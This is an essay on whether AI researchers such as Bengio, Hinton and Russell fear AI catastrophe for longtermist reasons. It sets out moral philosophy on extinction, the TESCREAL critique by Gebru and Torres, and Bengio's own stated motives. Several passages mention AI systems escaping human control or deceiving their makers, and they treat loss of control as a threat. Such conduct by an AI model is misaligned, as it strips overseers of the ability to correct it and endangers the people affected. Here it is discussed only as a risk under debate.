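# Why AI researchers who are not known as longtermists say they fear AI catastrophe

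## Reasons to fear human extinction, with and without longtermism

Some prominent AI researchers have warned that advanced AI could kill most or all of humanity, or permanently escape human control. The best known are Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Hundreds of their colleagues have signed similar public statements. Some critics trace this fear to longtermism, a school of moral philosophy concerned with the far future, and to a wider group of ideologies that the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres call TESCREAL. Judging that claim requires knowing what the researchers fear losing. They might fear for their own lives, their grandchildren's lives, humanity as such, or the trillions of people who could live later, and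 only the last of these fears is distinctively longtermist.

### Longtermism and existential risk

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) describe longtermism, in its weaker form, as the view that people should take particular care that the far future goes well. Strong longtermism is the view that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what anyone does today. By "the far future" they mean everything after some surprisingly distant date, for instance 100 years from now. Nearly everyone alive today, including small children, will be dead by then, so people who worry about the living are worrying almost entirely about the near future.

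Strong longtermism has an axiological version, about which outcomes are better, and a deontic version, about what people ought to do. Greaves and MacAskill mainly defend the axiological version, which concerns the most important decisions people face, such as how a society spends its money or how a person chooses a career. They claim that in these decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

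Greaves and MacAskill's argument depends on how many people might one day live. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, that gives 10,000 centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 10<sup>14</sup> lives. If digital minds spread across the Milky Way, the estimate rises to 10<sup>45</sup>. Nobody knows which scenario is right, so they use the expected number of lives, which is the average across scenarios weighted by probability. The largest scenarios dominate that average. Even a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10<sup>32</sup> lives to it. They compare this with one of the best near-term uses of money they know of, anti-malarial bednets, which save a life for around $4,000.

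In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. An existential catastrophe therefore doesn't have to involve extinction. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could qualify even if billions of people lived under it. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but not existential, because humanity could eventually recover.

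The definition concerns intelligent life rather than human beings, so it is debatable whether it would cover a case in which AI systems killed everyone and then built a flourishing civilisation of their own. Greaves and MacAskill likewise use "human" to include our descendants even if they are another species or non-biological, so long as their moral status is at least comparable to ours. Someone who fears for a grandchild would consider everyone's death a catastrophe whatever the AI systems built afterwards.

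### Four kinds of reason

Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, lists four things that might make extinction wrong: millions of people would never be born, rational life and civilisation would disappear, existing people would suffer pain or death, and there would be various psychological traumas. Finneron-Burns is writing as a contractualist, who judges an act by whether the agent could justify it to each person it affects, and so counts only the pain, deaths and traumas as reasons against extinction. At least one established moral theory therefore holds that killing everyone would be terribly wrong for reasons that don't depend on the people who would never be born.

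Classifying the reasons people give requires a slightly different list. A *present-people reason* is a concern about harm to people alive now. For example, someone might worry that a terrorist will use AI to design a virus that would kill her and her neighbours.

A *family reason* concerns the speaker's or the listener's children, grandchildren or other young people they care for. For example, a man might worry that his four-year-old granddaughter will not live to be thirty. Since she is already alive, this is also a present-people reason, but people express family reasons differently, and these can also include grandchildren they expect to have.

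A *continuation reason* for fearing extinction is that humanity or its culture should survive, and it does not depend on adding up the welfare of future lives. For example, a cellist may hate the thought that one day nobody will play Bach, without caring whether the future audience is a million people or a trillion.

A *far-future reason* to fear extinction depends on how many future lives would be lost. For example, a donor might pay for asteroid detection because an impact would prevent 10<sup>14</sup> lives, and would care much less if the number were small. Longtermism supplies this kind of reason.

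Torres, who co-wrote the TESCREAL account, uses a coarser division. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) sorts positions on human extinction into equivalence views, further-loss views and pro-extinctionist views, and applies each to a case in which an AI far more capable than people wipes them out. On an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, which includes the dying, the terror and the lives cut short. On a further-loss view, extinction is also bad because of something else that is lost. Present-people and family reasons are enough to explain why extinction is bad on an equivalence view. Continuation and far-future reasons both point to a further loss, and they are easy to confuse because both make extinction much worse than a disaster that leaves survivors.

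### Valuing humanity without counting lives

Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people are going to die even without extinction, many of them horribly and before their time. But other people will outlive them, whereas no one would survive extinction. Some philosophers think this makes extinction worse because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Others think of humanity as something that already exists and is worth conserving.

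Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, compares these two answers. On one, people should ensure humanity's survival because they have reason to maximise the number of happy lives ever lived, other things being equal. On the other, humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable as an end and not just as a means, and the fitting response to that value is to try to sustain humanity. The two answers differ on how much the number of future lives matters. If the aim is as many happy lives as possible, a future of 10<sup>45</sup> lives is incomparably better than one of 10<sup>14</sup> and there is a strong case for settling other planets, but a modest population on Earth may be enough if the aim is to keep humanity going.

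In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) uses two thought experiments to argue for the value of humanity's survival. In the first, you will live a normal lifespan, but thirty days after your death an asteroid will destroy the Earth. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent on the grounds that they would not be there to see it. Nor would many judge whether the asteroid was bad by weighing the end of all joy and friendship against the end of all torture and misery. They would simply be dismayed, and many of their projects would start to look pointless. A cancer researcher, for example, may be happy to work towards a cure that will arrive after her death, but not if nobody will be alive to use it.

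The asteroid kills the people you love, however, so the dismay might only be about losing them. The second thought experiment, which Scheffler takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, removes that explanation. Humanity has become infertile, and no one has given birth for twenty-five years. Everyone alive will live out a normal lifespan before humanity dies out, and no identifiable person loses anything by never having been born. Scheffler still expects widespread apathy and despair, and concludes that the arrival of strangers who do not yet exist matters to people more, in some respects, than their own survival does. In *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, a short version of the argument from 2013, he applies it to climate change and nuclear proliferation. He argues that people have obligations to their descendants, but also depend on having descendants for their own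 lives to go well.

It is far from clear how much this shows, because Scheffler is guessing how people would react, as he admits. The philosophers Susan Wolf and Harry Frankfurt objected that these reasons are self-regarding, because each of us wants to avoid losing our own sense of purpose. Mark Johnston, reviewing the lectures in Boston Review, adds that such a reason may not extend far into the future. If only an *imminent* end would demoralise us, we need humanity to last just a few generations beyond our deaths, and this reason would not lead us to fear a catastrophe in the year 2500.

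Johnston also doubts the comparison between strangers and loved ones, and tests it with a harsher case. Everyone you care about is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. If you save them, they will live normal lives, but after the last of them has died, a doomsday device will wipe out humanity. In the Boston Review piece, Johnston refines the case so that sheer numbers don't decide it, then admits he doesn't know which he would choose. That seems to me to describe most people, who are attached both to their loved ones and to humanity's survival and have never had to rank the two.

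Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong the species are partial ones, which come from the particular attachments and projects of the last few generations. Handfield considers impartial reasons less dependable and thinks that in time they will probably favour hastening extinction. If that is correct, people who care about humanity's survival can rely more on their attachment to its continuing than on the total value of future lives.

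### Two tests for a stated worry

Two questions help to sort statements about extinction. The first is whether the worry would remain if the welfare of everyone born after today's grandchildren had no weight. The man worried about his granddaughter would be exactly as worried. The asteroid donor would lose nearly all of his reason for giving. The cellist would keep her reason for concern, since she was never adding up anyone's welfare.

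The second question comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked whether the bigger step down is from peace to the 99% war or from the 99% war to human extinction. He expected most people to choose the first, and thought they were badly wrong.

With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the 99% war kills roughly 8.12 billion people, and killing the rest adds 82 million deaths. For someone who counts only present people, the step from peace to the 99% war is therefore 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. A longtermist also counts everyone who would have descended from the survivors. Assuming that the survivors would have rebuilt, extinction loses 10<sup>14</sup> future lives even on the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's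 estimates. The second step is then about 12,000 times as large as the first.

People can agree with Parfit's comparison without being longtermists. Parfit expected agreement from utilitarians, who add up happiness, and from people who care most about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, all of which would end with the last survivors. The question about grandchildren separates these two groups.

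| Kind of reason | If the welfare of people born after today's grandchildren had no weight | The larger loss in Parfit's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Present-people | The worry remains | Peace to 99% dead |
| Family | The worry remains | Peace to 99% dead |
| Continuation | The worry remains | 99% dead to everyone dead |
| Far-future | The worry mostly disappears | 99% dead to everyone dead |

### What a 1% risk means for people now alive

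Even if the far future is ignored, an unlikely extinction can be a major concern. Suppose there is a 1% chance that humanity will go extinct soon enough to kill essentially everyone now alive. The expected number of deaths among the 8.2 billion people alive today is then 82 million, which is more than die in a year from all causes together. (Parfit's final step gives the same figure, but from the certain death of 1% of people rather than a 1% chance of death for everyone.) Either nobody or everybody would die of this cause, but the expected figure is useful for comparing the risk with other dangers.

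At the $4,000 it costs to save a life with bednets, preventing 82 million deaths would be worth about $328 billion. A government that cared only about people alive today could spend that much on removing the risk and do as much good per dollar as bednets do. The sum shrinks if the danger is several decades away, because many people now alive will have died of other causes by then and the rest will have fewer years to lose. It also depends on the 1% risk estimate, which has to be judged on evidence about AI rather than moral philosophy.

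Considering the far future makes the most difference when the probability of extinction is tiny. Greaves, in a review of Scheffler's later book *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, takes 10<sup>16</sup> as a fairly conservative estimate of the number of future people. On that estimate, an extra 0.00001% chance of imminent extinction is about as bad as an event that kills a tenth of the population. Among people now alive, the same added risk amounts to 820 expected deaths, fewer than die on the world's roads in a day. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% can therefore be greatly alarmed out of concern for present people alone, while someone greatly alarmed by a risk of one in ten million is probably thinking of the far future.

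### Mixed reasons, and silence about the far future

These reasons are compatible. A computer scientist can fear her own death, her son's death and the end of mathematics, and also believe that trillions of future lives are at stake. Longtermism does not require her to think the near-term losses are small. Greaves and MacAskill explicitly make a comparative claim, that the benefits available now may be large but those available in the far future may be many times larger.

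Greaves goes further and accepts that most of Scheffler's alternative is true of people. Scheffler's later book gives four reasons to care about future generations: the value of our own activities depends on them, we love humanity, we value things that would perish with it, and we and our successors depend on each other. Greaves thinks that people care in these ways because of a broadly utilitarian fact, that future generations matter, which they recognise and, being somewhat decent, respond to. On that reading, a continuation reason may rest on a far-future reason, and readers cannot tell from the speaker's words alone whether it does.

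A researcher's silence about longtermism is even weaker evidence of whether he accepts it. A scientist who tells an interviewer that he fears for his grandchildren may never have thought about people in the year 3000, or he may think about them constantly and expect the audience to care more about children. His stated reason does not depend on longtermism, but he should be called "not a longtermist" only if he has said he rejects the view.

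## The critics' account of where concern about AI catastrophe comes from

Gebru and Torres made their case in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a paper published in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They had coined the acronym while Torres was curating a series on eugenics for the magazine Truthdig, according to the transcript of *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a Truthdig live event with both of them. Their paper mainly explains why people want to build AGI. They treat fear of AGI as the other half of the same belief system, so their explanation of the fear depends on whether wanting to build AGI and fearing it really do belong to one belief system.

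### From eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres asked which ideologies keep people trying to build AGI, since earlier attempts had mostly failed and, in their view, had done real harm. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, which shares their paper's title, they read what leading figures in the movement to build AGI had written, and drew on journalists' investigations of projects and financial ties and other scholars' histories of eugenics and transhumanism. That is a reasonable way to learn what founders and funders believe, but it can't show how common those beliefs are among the many thousands of AI researchers.

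The critics' account starts with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who argued in 1869 that people inherit their abilities and that selective marriages could produce a more gifted race. Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Eugenicists wanted the "fit" to have more children and the "unfit" to have fewer or none, and some governments used force. According to Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which follows the paper closely, California sterilised people from 1909 until 1979, and Nazi Germany used its programme as a template.

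The biologist Julian Huxley connects eugenics to transhumanism. In 1957 he popularised the word "transhumanism" for the idea that the human species could transcend itself, and two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. By the 1990s, genetic engineering had made it conceivable to "improve" people within a single generation, with individuals making the choice instead of the state. Gebru and Torres call this second-wave eugenics. Its supporters say they reject the prejudices of Galton's followers, but Gebru and Torres doubt that they do.

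They then connect transhumanism to six other movements:

- Transhumanists want to use technology to make people smarter, healthier and longer-lived, until they become "posthuman".
- Extropians, who founded the Extropy Institute in 1988, were libertarian transhumanists who wanted intelligence and lifespans to grow without limit.
- Singularitarians expect self-improving AI to bring about a rupture in history, after which change becomes too fast to understand.
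- Cosmists want posthumans and sentient machines to spread beyond Earth and re-engineer the universe.
- Rationalists try to reason better. They gathered around LessWrong, a blog that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and many of them concluded that AI was among the most important problems in the world.
- Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible. They began with global poverty, and some later moved on to AI.
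- Longtermists came last, in the late 2010s, and drew on Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain 10<sup>58</sup> digital people.

The last step in the critics' account is the pursuit of AGI. Ben Goertzel, a transhumanist who later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007 and wanted to create what he called "transhuman AGI". Shane Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI", co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. OpenAI and Anthropic followed, and Gebru and Torres trace early money for all three companies to people in the bundle. Torres states the motive most directly in *TESCREAL*, a later reference entry. On Torres's account, people pursue AGI because a superintelligence could take over the work of creating a utopia in which posthumans colonise the universe, and because that utopia is probably out of reach without AGI.

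### Seven movements as one bundle

A common ancestor doesn't show that movements are closely connected, so Gebru and Torres argue that these seven also share members, beliefs about how history will end, discriminatory attitudes and a great deal of influence over the technology industry.

The overlap in membership is fairly easy to check, at least among leaders. Bostrom was an active Extropian in the 1990s, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later helped found longtermism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian, and founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 and LessWrong in 2009.

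The critics trace the fear to a shared picture of the end of history, in which an AGI would end disease and suffering if it had the right values and end humanity if it had the wrong ones. Gebru and Torres call these two stories "two sides of the same coin". Both assume that a godlike machine is possible, and people can use either to justify building one, whether to reach utopia or to make sure that responsible people get there first. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres traces AI's boosters and its "doomers" to common origins in the bundle. But some people who fear AGI think nobody should build it, so they aren't using the danger to justify a race.

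Gebru and Torres draw their evidence of discriminatory attitudes from old emails, published work and internal documents, which Globaia sorts by movement. In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence, and other members worried that the press would brand transhumanists as neo-Nazis. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will outbreed more intelligent ones, though Bostrom added that this would happen too slowly to matter. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people that, according to the former effective altruist Carla Cremer, deducted points from a candidate with an IQ of 100. All this reflects badly on the people involved, but it is much weaker evidence about someone who arrived decades later and adopted one of these movements' ideas, such as the difficulty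 of controlling a machine smarter than its makers.

Gebru and Torres accept that "not everyone associated with the goal of building AGI subscribes to these worldviews", and that some people working on AGI may not notice how close they are to the TESCREAL communities. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, also traces the values behind only "much of" the goal of building AGI to eugenics. Gebru and Torres could therefore be right about OpenAI's founders even if Bengio, Hinton and Russell had never cared about posthumans. But further evidence would then be needed to connect this history to what those three fear.

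Part of the paper's argument does not depend on its historical claims. Engineers test a product against the job they designed it for, but a system meant to do everything has no specific job, so Gebru and Torres conclude that nobody can properly test it for safety. One of their examples is Galactica, a language model that Meta advertised for summarising academic papers, solving maths problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demo after three days, by which time users had produced authoritative-sounding nonsense with it on subjects from crushed glass to antisemitism. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with well-defined purposes instead.

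### What critics have said about Bengio and Hinton

Gebru had applied the label to Bengio almost a year before the paper came out. In May 2023 Bengio published the blog post "How Rogue AIs may Arise", which harfe (2023) copied onto LessWrong in *Yoshua Bengio*. Bengio begins with the general agreement that governments should regulate AI to protect the public from discrimination, bias and disinformation, then discusses the possibility of AI systems escaping human control.

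Gebru wrote on social media that Bengio had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle". Her grounds were that he had written about "rogue AI" and prominently cited people like Bostrom. Most of the rest of her thread is about Bostrom. She quoted a 1996 email in which he wrote that Black people are less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. She also pointed out that Bengio had signed an open letter about pausing AI which cited Bostrom, and told the field to deal with its own problems before trying to save humanity. People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023) reported the thread on 24 May, and noted that Bostrom had apologised for the email without explicitly addressing what he had said about IQ.

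Gebru's grounds are good evidence that Bengio had read Bostrom and found him useful, but they are little evidence of what Bengio is afraid of losing. Galton developed the statistical idea of regression, and people who use it today don't thereby accept his views on marriage. Citing Bostrom on the enormous value of the future would suggest longtermism, while citing him on how a machine might pursue its goals in unexpected ways would be compatible with any of the four kinds of reason. Bengio has also rejected the choice between present and future harms, and his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* calls for regulation that covers all of them and puts human rights at its core.

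Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, had a different objection to Hinton, who had just begun to warn publicly about AI after a decade at the company. She was upset that he hadn't spoken out earlier, especially after Google ousted Gebru in 2020. Fortune (2023) quoted her complaint that he was ignoring discrimination, hateful language and non-consensual pornography "to worry about something farther off". A catastrophe in 2040 would be farther off than these harms, but most people now alive would still be alive then. Mitchell's criticism was about Hinton's priorities and doesn't depend on whether he got the worry from longtermists.

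Globaia lists none of the three researchers under the seven ideologies, though its guide includes a definition of AGI from Russell and his co-author Peter Norvig. The label therefore rests on an explicit accusation in Bengio's case, but for Hinton and Russell it would have to rest on the general claim that people who fear AI catastrophe got the fear from these ideologies.

### How people come to share the worry

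Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in a special issue of First Monday on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, reports that the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, argued that a small group of industrialists limits what mainstream computer science publications can say. In another paper in the issue, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) look at how concern about AI catastrophe spreads. They describe an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge, which they say has grown since the early 2000s out of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk.

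Ahmed and colleagues studied four of the AI safety community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. Their introduction follows an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group and reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The student then looks for the career that will do the most good, takes a job building language models, and spends her spare time reading forum posts about making them safer. At each step she learns facts and values from the same people. Ahmed and colleagues say the members' culture "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims", and that outsiders need to understand this culture to judge those claims.

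This account is more useful than the family tree for explaining how a particular person came to worry, because it describes a route someone could have taken. In Overthink's interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed says recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or maths, with some from philosophy and physics. They shared a reading list that included MacAskill's books and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Academic computer scientists also belonged to the community, but its ideas were not mainstream in their field.

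Ahmed also says that some sceptics on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT came out, a release she regards as a marketing stunt. But these sceptics had known about the moral arguments for some time without worrying, and ChatGPT changed their impression of what the machines could do. The community may still have mattered, because it had already given them a way to interpret what they saw.

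The study is limited in what it can show about researchers like Hinton. Ahmed and her colleagues started with the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to effective altruist and longtermist causes. A search that starts there will find plenty of effective altruists, but it could easily miss a professor who became worried on his own after forty years of work on neural networks.

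### A criticism that does not rest on eugenics

AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates the social effects of automated systems, has made a milder criticism that doesn't involve eugenics. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they object to the way longtermists and effective altruists reason about AI and think this reasoning suits AI companies.

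One of the critics' complaints is about technological determinism. They say that people who treat AGI as inevitable ask how to align it with human values instead of whether anyone should build it. This complaint applies to many company executives, but hardly applies to someone who wants to stop AGI from being built.

Loi and colleagues also accuse longtermists of false precision. We can estimate the probability of heads by tossing a coin many times, but nobody can run repeated trials of AGI, so researchers poll experts for their personal judgments. Longtermists then multiply these estimates by a huge number of future lives. Loi and colleagues suspect that this method favours dangers with short, simple chains of causes. Human rights violations, for example, might weaken democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate against an existential threat. Loi and colleagues consider this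 route to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI, but say longtermists give it far less attention.

The critics' remaining philosophical complaint is that expected-value calculations about extinction depend on a disputed moral view, even though they look neutral because almost everyone agrees that extinction is bad. The calculations allow any right to be violated if the benefit to others is large enough, and many people think some rights should never be violated for that reason.

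Loi and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance of affecting virtually infinite future generations, which would outweigh any concern about the present. But a 1% chance of extinction in the near future is a major concern even if only people now alive count. Their objection to multiplying by future lives therefore doesn't apply to researchers whose stated concern is for people now alive. Their objection that the 1% is a personal judgment still applies, because those researchers' estimates are personal judgments too.

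They add that extinction is a convenient worry for a company. If AI stays under control, the profits continue, and if it kills everyone, profits will no longer matter. Neither possibility costs the company money today, and safety research makes it look responsible while it avoids accountability for more immediate harms. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* similarly argues that governments can use the apparent inevitability of AGI as an excuse for doing nothing about the systems people already use.

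### Origins, motives, money and interests

These critics make claims about where the worry came from, what motivates the people who have it, who funds their work and whose interests the worry serves. Each claim can be true while the others are false. For example, a chemist might read in a crank's pamphlet that there is lead in the water, worry about it because of her children, research it on a public salary, and unintentionally help a company sell water filters. Discrediting the pamphlet would not reveal her motives or rule out lead in the water.

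If the critics are right about origins, researchers who fear catastrophe should be using ideas from Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their circle, and should often be able to name the book or colleague that introduced them. Someone who got the idea elsewhere would be a counterexample, and other sources did exist. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of "the dominance of the machine" as machines became more capable. The essay appeared three years after Huxley's essay on transhumanism but 28 years before the Extropy Institute opened. Even if researchers' ideas share an origin, we can't infer from it whether they will talk about their grandchildren or the far future, because people often borrow an argument but have their own reasons for caring about its conclusion.

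The researchers' stated reasons are most useful for testing the claim about motives. If TESCREAL ideas move them, they should at least sometimes cite far-future reasons, such as trillions of future lives or humanity's cosmic potential, particularly to sympathetic audiences. They should be much less worried if they gave no weight to the welfare of people born after today's grandchildren. They should also want someone to build superintelligence eventually. In Torres's account of these ideas, utopia depends on superintelligence, so a world that decided never to build it would lose nearly everything that matters. A researcher who would be content to live in that world doesn't fit the claim, whatever he has read, and is stronger evidence against it than one who talks only about his children.

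A looser version of the claim is much harder to test. Gebru and Torres associate the bundle with both Yudkowsky, who wants to shut down AI development, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed it up. If the same ideology can lead to either position, knowing that someone holds it doesn't help predict what he will say about the danger. Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative.

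Funders might persuade researchers to worry about AI catastrophe. If so, the researchers should have become worried after the money arrived, and they should repeat the funders' reasons, including those about the far future. Or funders might pay people who were already worried, which would let them publish more and talk to more journalists. These people could be sincere and worry for any reason, but the public would hear from them more than their share of the field would suggest. In both cases, researchers with secure jobs and no such funding should be less likely to raise the alarm.

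Whether the worry serves AI companies doesn't depend on why people have it. A man's sincere fear for his granddaughter could help a company look responsible. The claim about interests depends more on what researchers ask for. If Loi and colleagues are right, worried researchers should mostly ask for things that cost companies little, such as more alignment research, and companies should welcome them. Companies should be much less welcoming to a researcher who has the same fear but wants legal liability for harms or a halt to training more powerful systems.

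## Yoshua Bengio's stated reasons

Gebru accused Bengio of joining the TESCREAL bundle. His fullest account of how he came to worry about AI is *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post from August 2023. He wrote it partly because the BBC had run a headline saying he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

### How he changed his mind

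For most of a career that began in 1986, Bengio treated AI as pure science. Computers were so far from human abilities that he gave little thought to how people might misuse his results. He had known for about a decade, partly through his student David Krueger, that some people feared AI might threaten humanity, but he didn't pay much attention.

In 2019 Bengio read a preprint of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which made him more aware that people might lose control of machines more capable than themselves. He writes that he understood the argument "intellectually", but he kept trying to give neural networks the ability to reason deliberately. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would bring large benefits long before it became dangerous. It also seemed difficult to design safety measures for machines that nobody yet knew how to build. In the meantime, he favoured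 regulations against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, the gaps worried him less than the system impressed him, because it had largely mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then reasoned noticeably better, and he suspected that OpenAI had achieved this mostly with more computing power and data. He had also spent two years on his own method that might supply the missing reasoning ability. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His 2023 FAQ gives the new range with 95% confidence and the old one as 20 to 100 years, so these figures are best read as rough judgments.

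Bengio adopted Hinton's argument that AI would not stay at the human level for long. Computers can share what they have learned with one another very quickly, whereas human speech carries about 39 bits per second. A machine that worked on the same principles as the brain would therefore soon surpass it.

Bengio also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable, which he had begun to suspect when he read Russell. He thought dangerous AI might be only five years away. In Lovely's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023, he describes putting these two beliefs together as "one plus one equals two".

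Neither belief is about ethics. Bengio asked whether his research still fitted his values, but he doesn't say that his values had changed. He thinks the leading researchers who disagree about the danger "share humanist values". He attributes their disagreement to uncertainty and psychological bias, and doesn't suggest that they care about different people.

The shorter estimate changed who was likely to be harmed. Bengio had a grandson who was 20 months old in August 2023. The boy would be between 6 and 21 when human-level AI arrived on the new estimate, whereas on the old one he would have been at least 21 and possibly over a hundred. Bengio has since warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence within a decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*.

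This history is some evidence against a longtermist motive. If extinction would prevent 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, it would be about as bad in 2100 as in 2030. A strong longtermist who accepted Russell's argument in 2019 would have had a powerful reason to act even if the danger was a century away. Bengio accepted much of the argument and carried on as before, then became alarmed when the danger seemed likely to come within his family's lifetime. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a longtermist who thought that useful safety work was impossible in 2019 might also have waited.

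Bengio now says that new evidence alone would not have been enough to change his mind. In 2026 he told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that he had wanted to feel good about his work and so had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was distant. He mentioned a Buddhist idea that people often need one emotion to overcome another, and said that for him that emotion was love of his children. He gave Fortune a similar account in Goldman's *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix* (2026), recalling that he avoided certain thoughts about his research until the problem "exploded in my face thinking about my children". But he already had children in 2019, so his love for them can't explain why he changed his mind in 2023 rather than four years earlier. ChatGPT has to be part of the explanation, and perhaps his grandson does too.

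### His children, and other people's

Bengio gave a family reason in August 2023, when he wrote that his grandson was "very present" in his thoughts. He said he could not ignore the empathy he felt for the boy and "for the multitudes whose lives may be deeply affected or destroyed". The "multitudes" are most naturally read as people alive when the catastrophe happens, since only someone who exists can have their life destroyed. They could include people born decades from now, but Bengio doesn't mention the people who would never be born.

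Bengio opens his April 2025 TED talk, *The Catastrophic Risks of AI*, with a story about his young son Patrick learning to read his name from lettered blocks. He describes a child's growing abilities as a source of joy, and says he wouldn't want a world without human joy. He then recalls January 2023, when his grandson Clarence was playing with the same toys while Bengio played with ChatGPT and began to realise how quickly AI was advancing.

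That year he reused a passage from the talk when he launched LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer kinds of AI. In *Introducing LawZero*, he compares AI development to driving up an unfamiliar mountain road in thick fog, with no guardrails. His children, grandchild and students are in the car with him, and he asks readers who is riding with them. He says his motivation is "not fear for myself but love", both for his own children and for "all the children" whose future is at risk.

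These are family reasons that he extends to other people's families. He asks each reader to think of a particular person, which would be an odd way to argue if he were mainly worried about trillions of people who might never be born. He also says that every advanced AI system should have protecting "human joy and endeavour" as its guiding principle. That could be a continuation reason, since someone can want human endeavour to go on without asking how many people will take part. It could also mean that children should be able to grow up and enjoy their lives.

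A TED talk is meant to persuade, and Bengio knows that talking about children persuades people. He told 80,000 Hours that campaigners with little time can only reach the public through its existing concerns, such as jobs and AI's effects on children. He might therefore talk about his grandson in public and discuss the far future only with people who are receptive to it.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin recorded on 16 April 2026 and which lasts more than two hours, Bengio never mentions future generations or the number of people who might one day live. He talks instead about his children, saying he wants them to have a future and "a democracy for them to live in". His audience was probably receptive to far-future reasons, since 80,000 Hours grew out of effective altruism and MacAskill, one of the philosophers who made the case for strong longtermism, co-founded it.

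### A 1% risk

In the same interview, Bengio says he cannot sit and watch if there is "even a 1% chance that we all die". A 1% chance means 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, so acting on a risk that small makes sense without considering the far future.

Bengio relies on the precautionary principle, which he explains as being careful when an action might lead to something terrible and nobody knows how likely that is. The probability could be 0.1%, 1% or 90%, and respected researchers disagree. Wiblin recalled that Bengio had once estimated the chance of doom at 20%, but Bengio now prefers not to give a number because there are no scientific data from which to calculate one.

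Bengio then made a much more extreme remark, which, taken literally, is the most longtermist-sounding thing he says in the interview. He said that as long as the probability isn't 10<sup>-20</sup>, he isn't happy and will do something about it. At that probability, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is less than a ten-billionth of one death, which couldn't justify much effort. Greaves and MacAskill's largest estimate of the number of future lives, 10<sup>45</sup>, could justify it, because the expected loss would still be 10<sup>25</sup> lives.

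Bengio was probably exaggerating when he gave the figure of 10<sup>-20</sup>. Shortly before, he had said that people approaching superintelligence should be about 99.999% sure that it won't deceive them. That leaves a risk of 1 in 100,000, which is a million billion times larger. If every such failure killed everyone, the expected death toll would be 82,000, and someone who cared only about people alive today could reasonably want to prevent those deaths. Bengio also mentioned "the future of my children" when he gave the smaller figure.

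### Why he prefers "loss of control"

Bengio told Lovely that "loss of control" is a better term than "existential risk", because people could lose control of an AI system that doesn't destroy them. He compared such a system to an escaped animal, which might do little damage before people catch it if it is weak, but might kill a great many people if it is very powerful. Extinction is the most extreme outcome, and he hopes it is unlikely.

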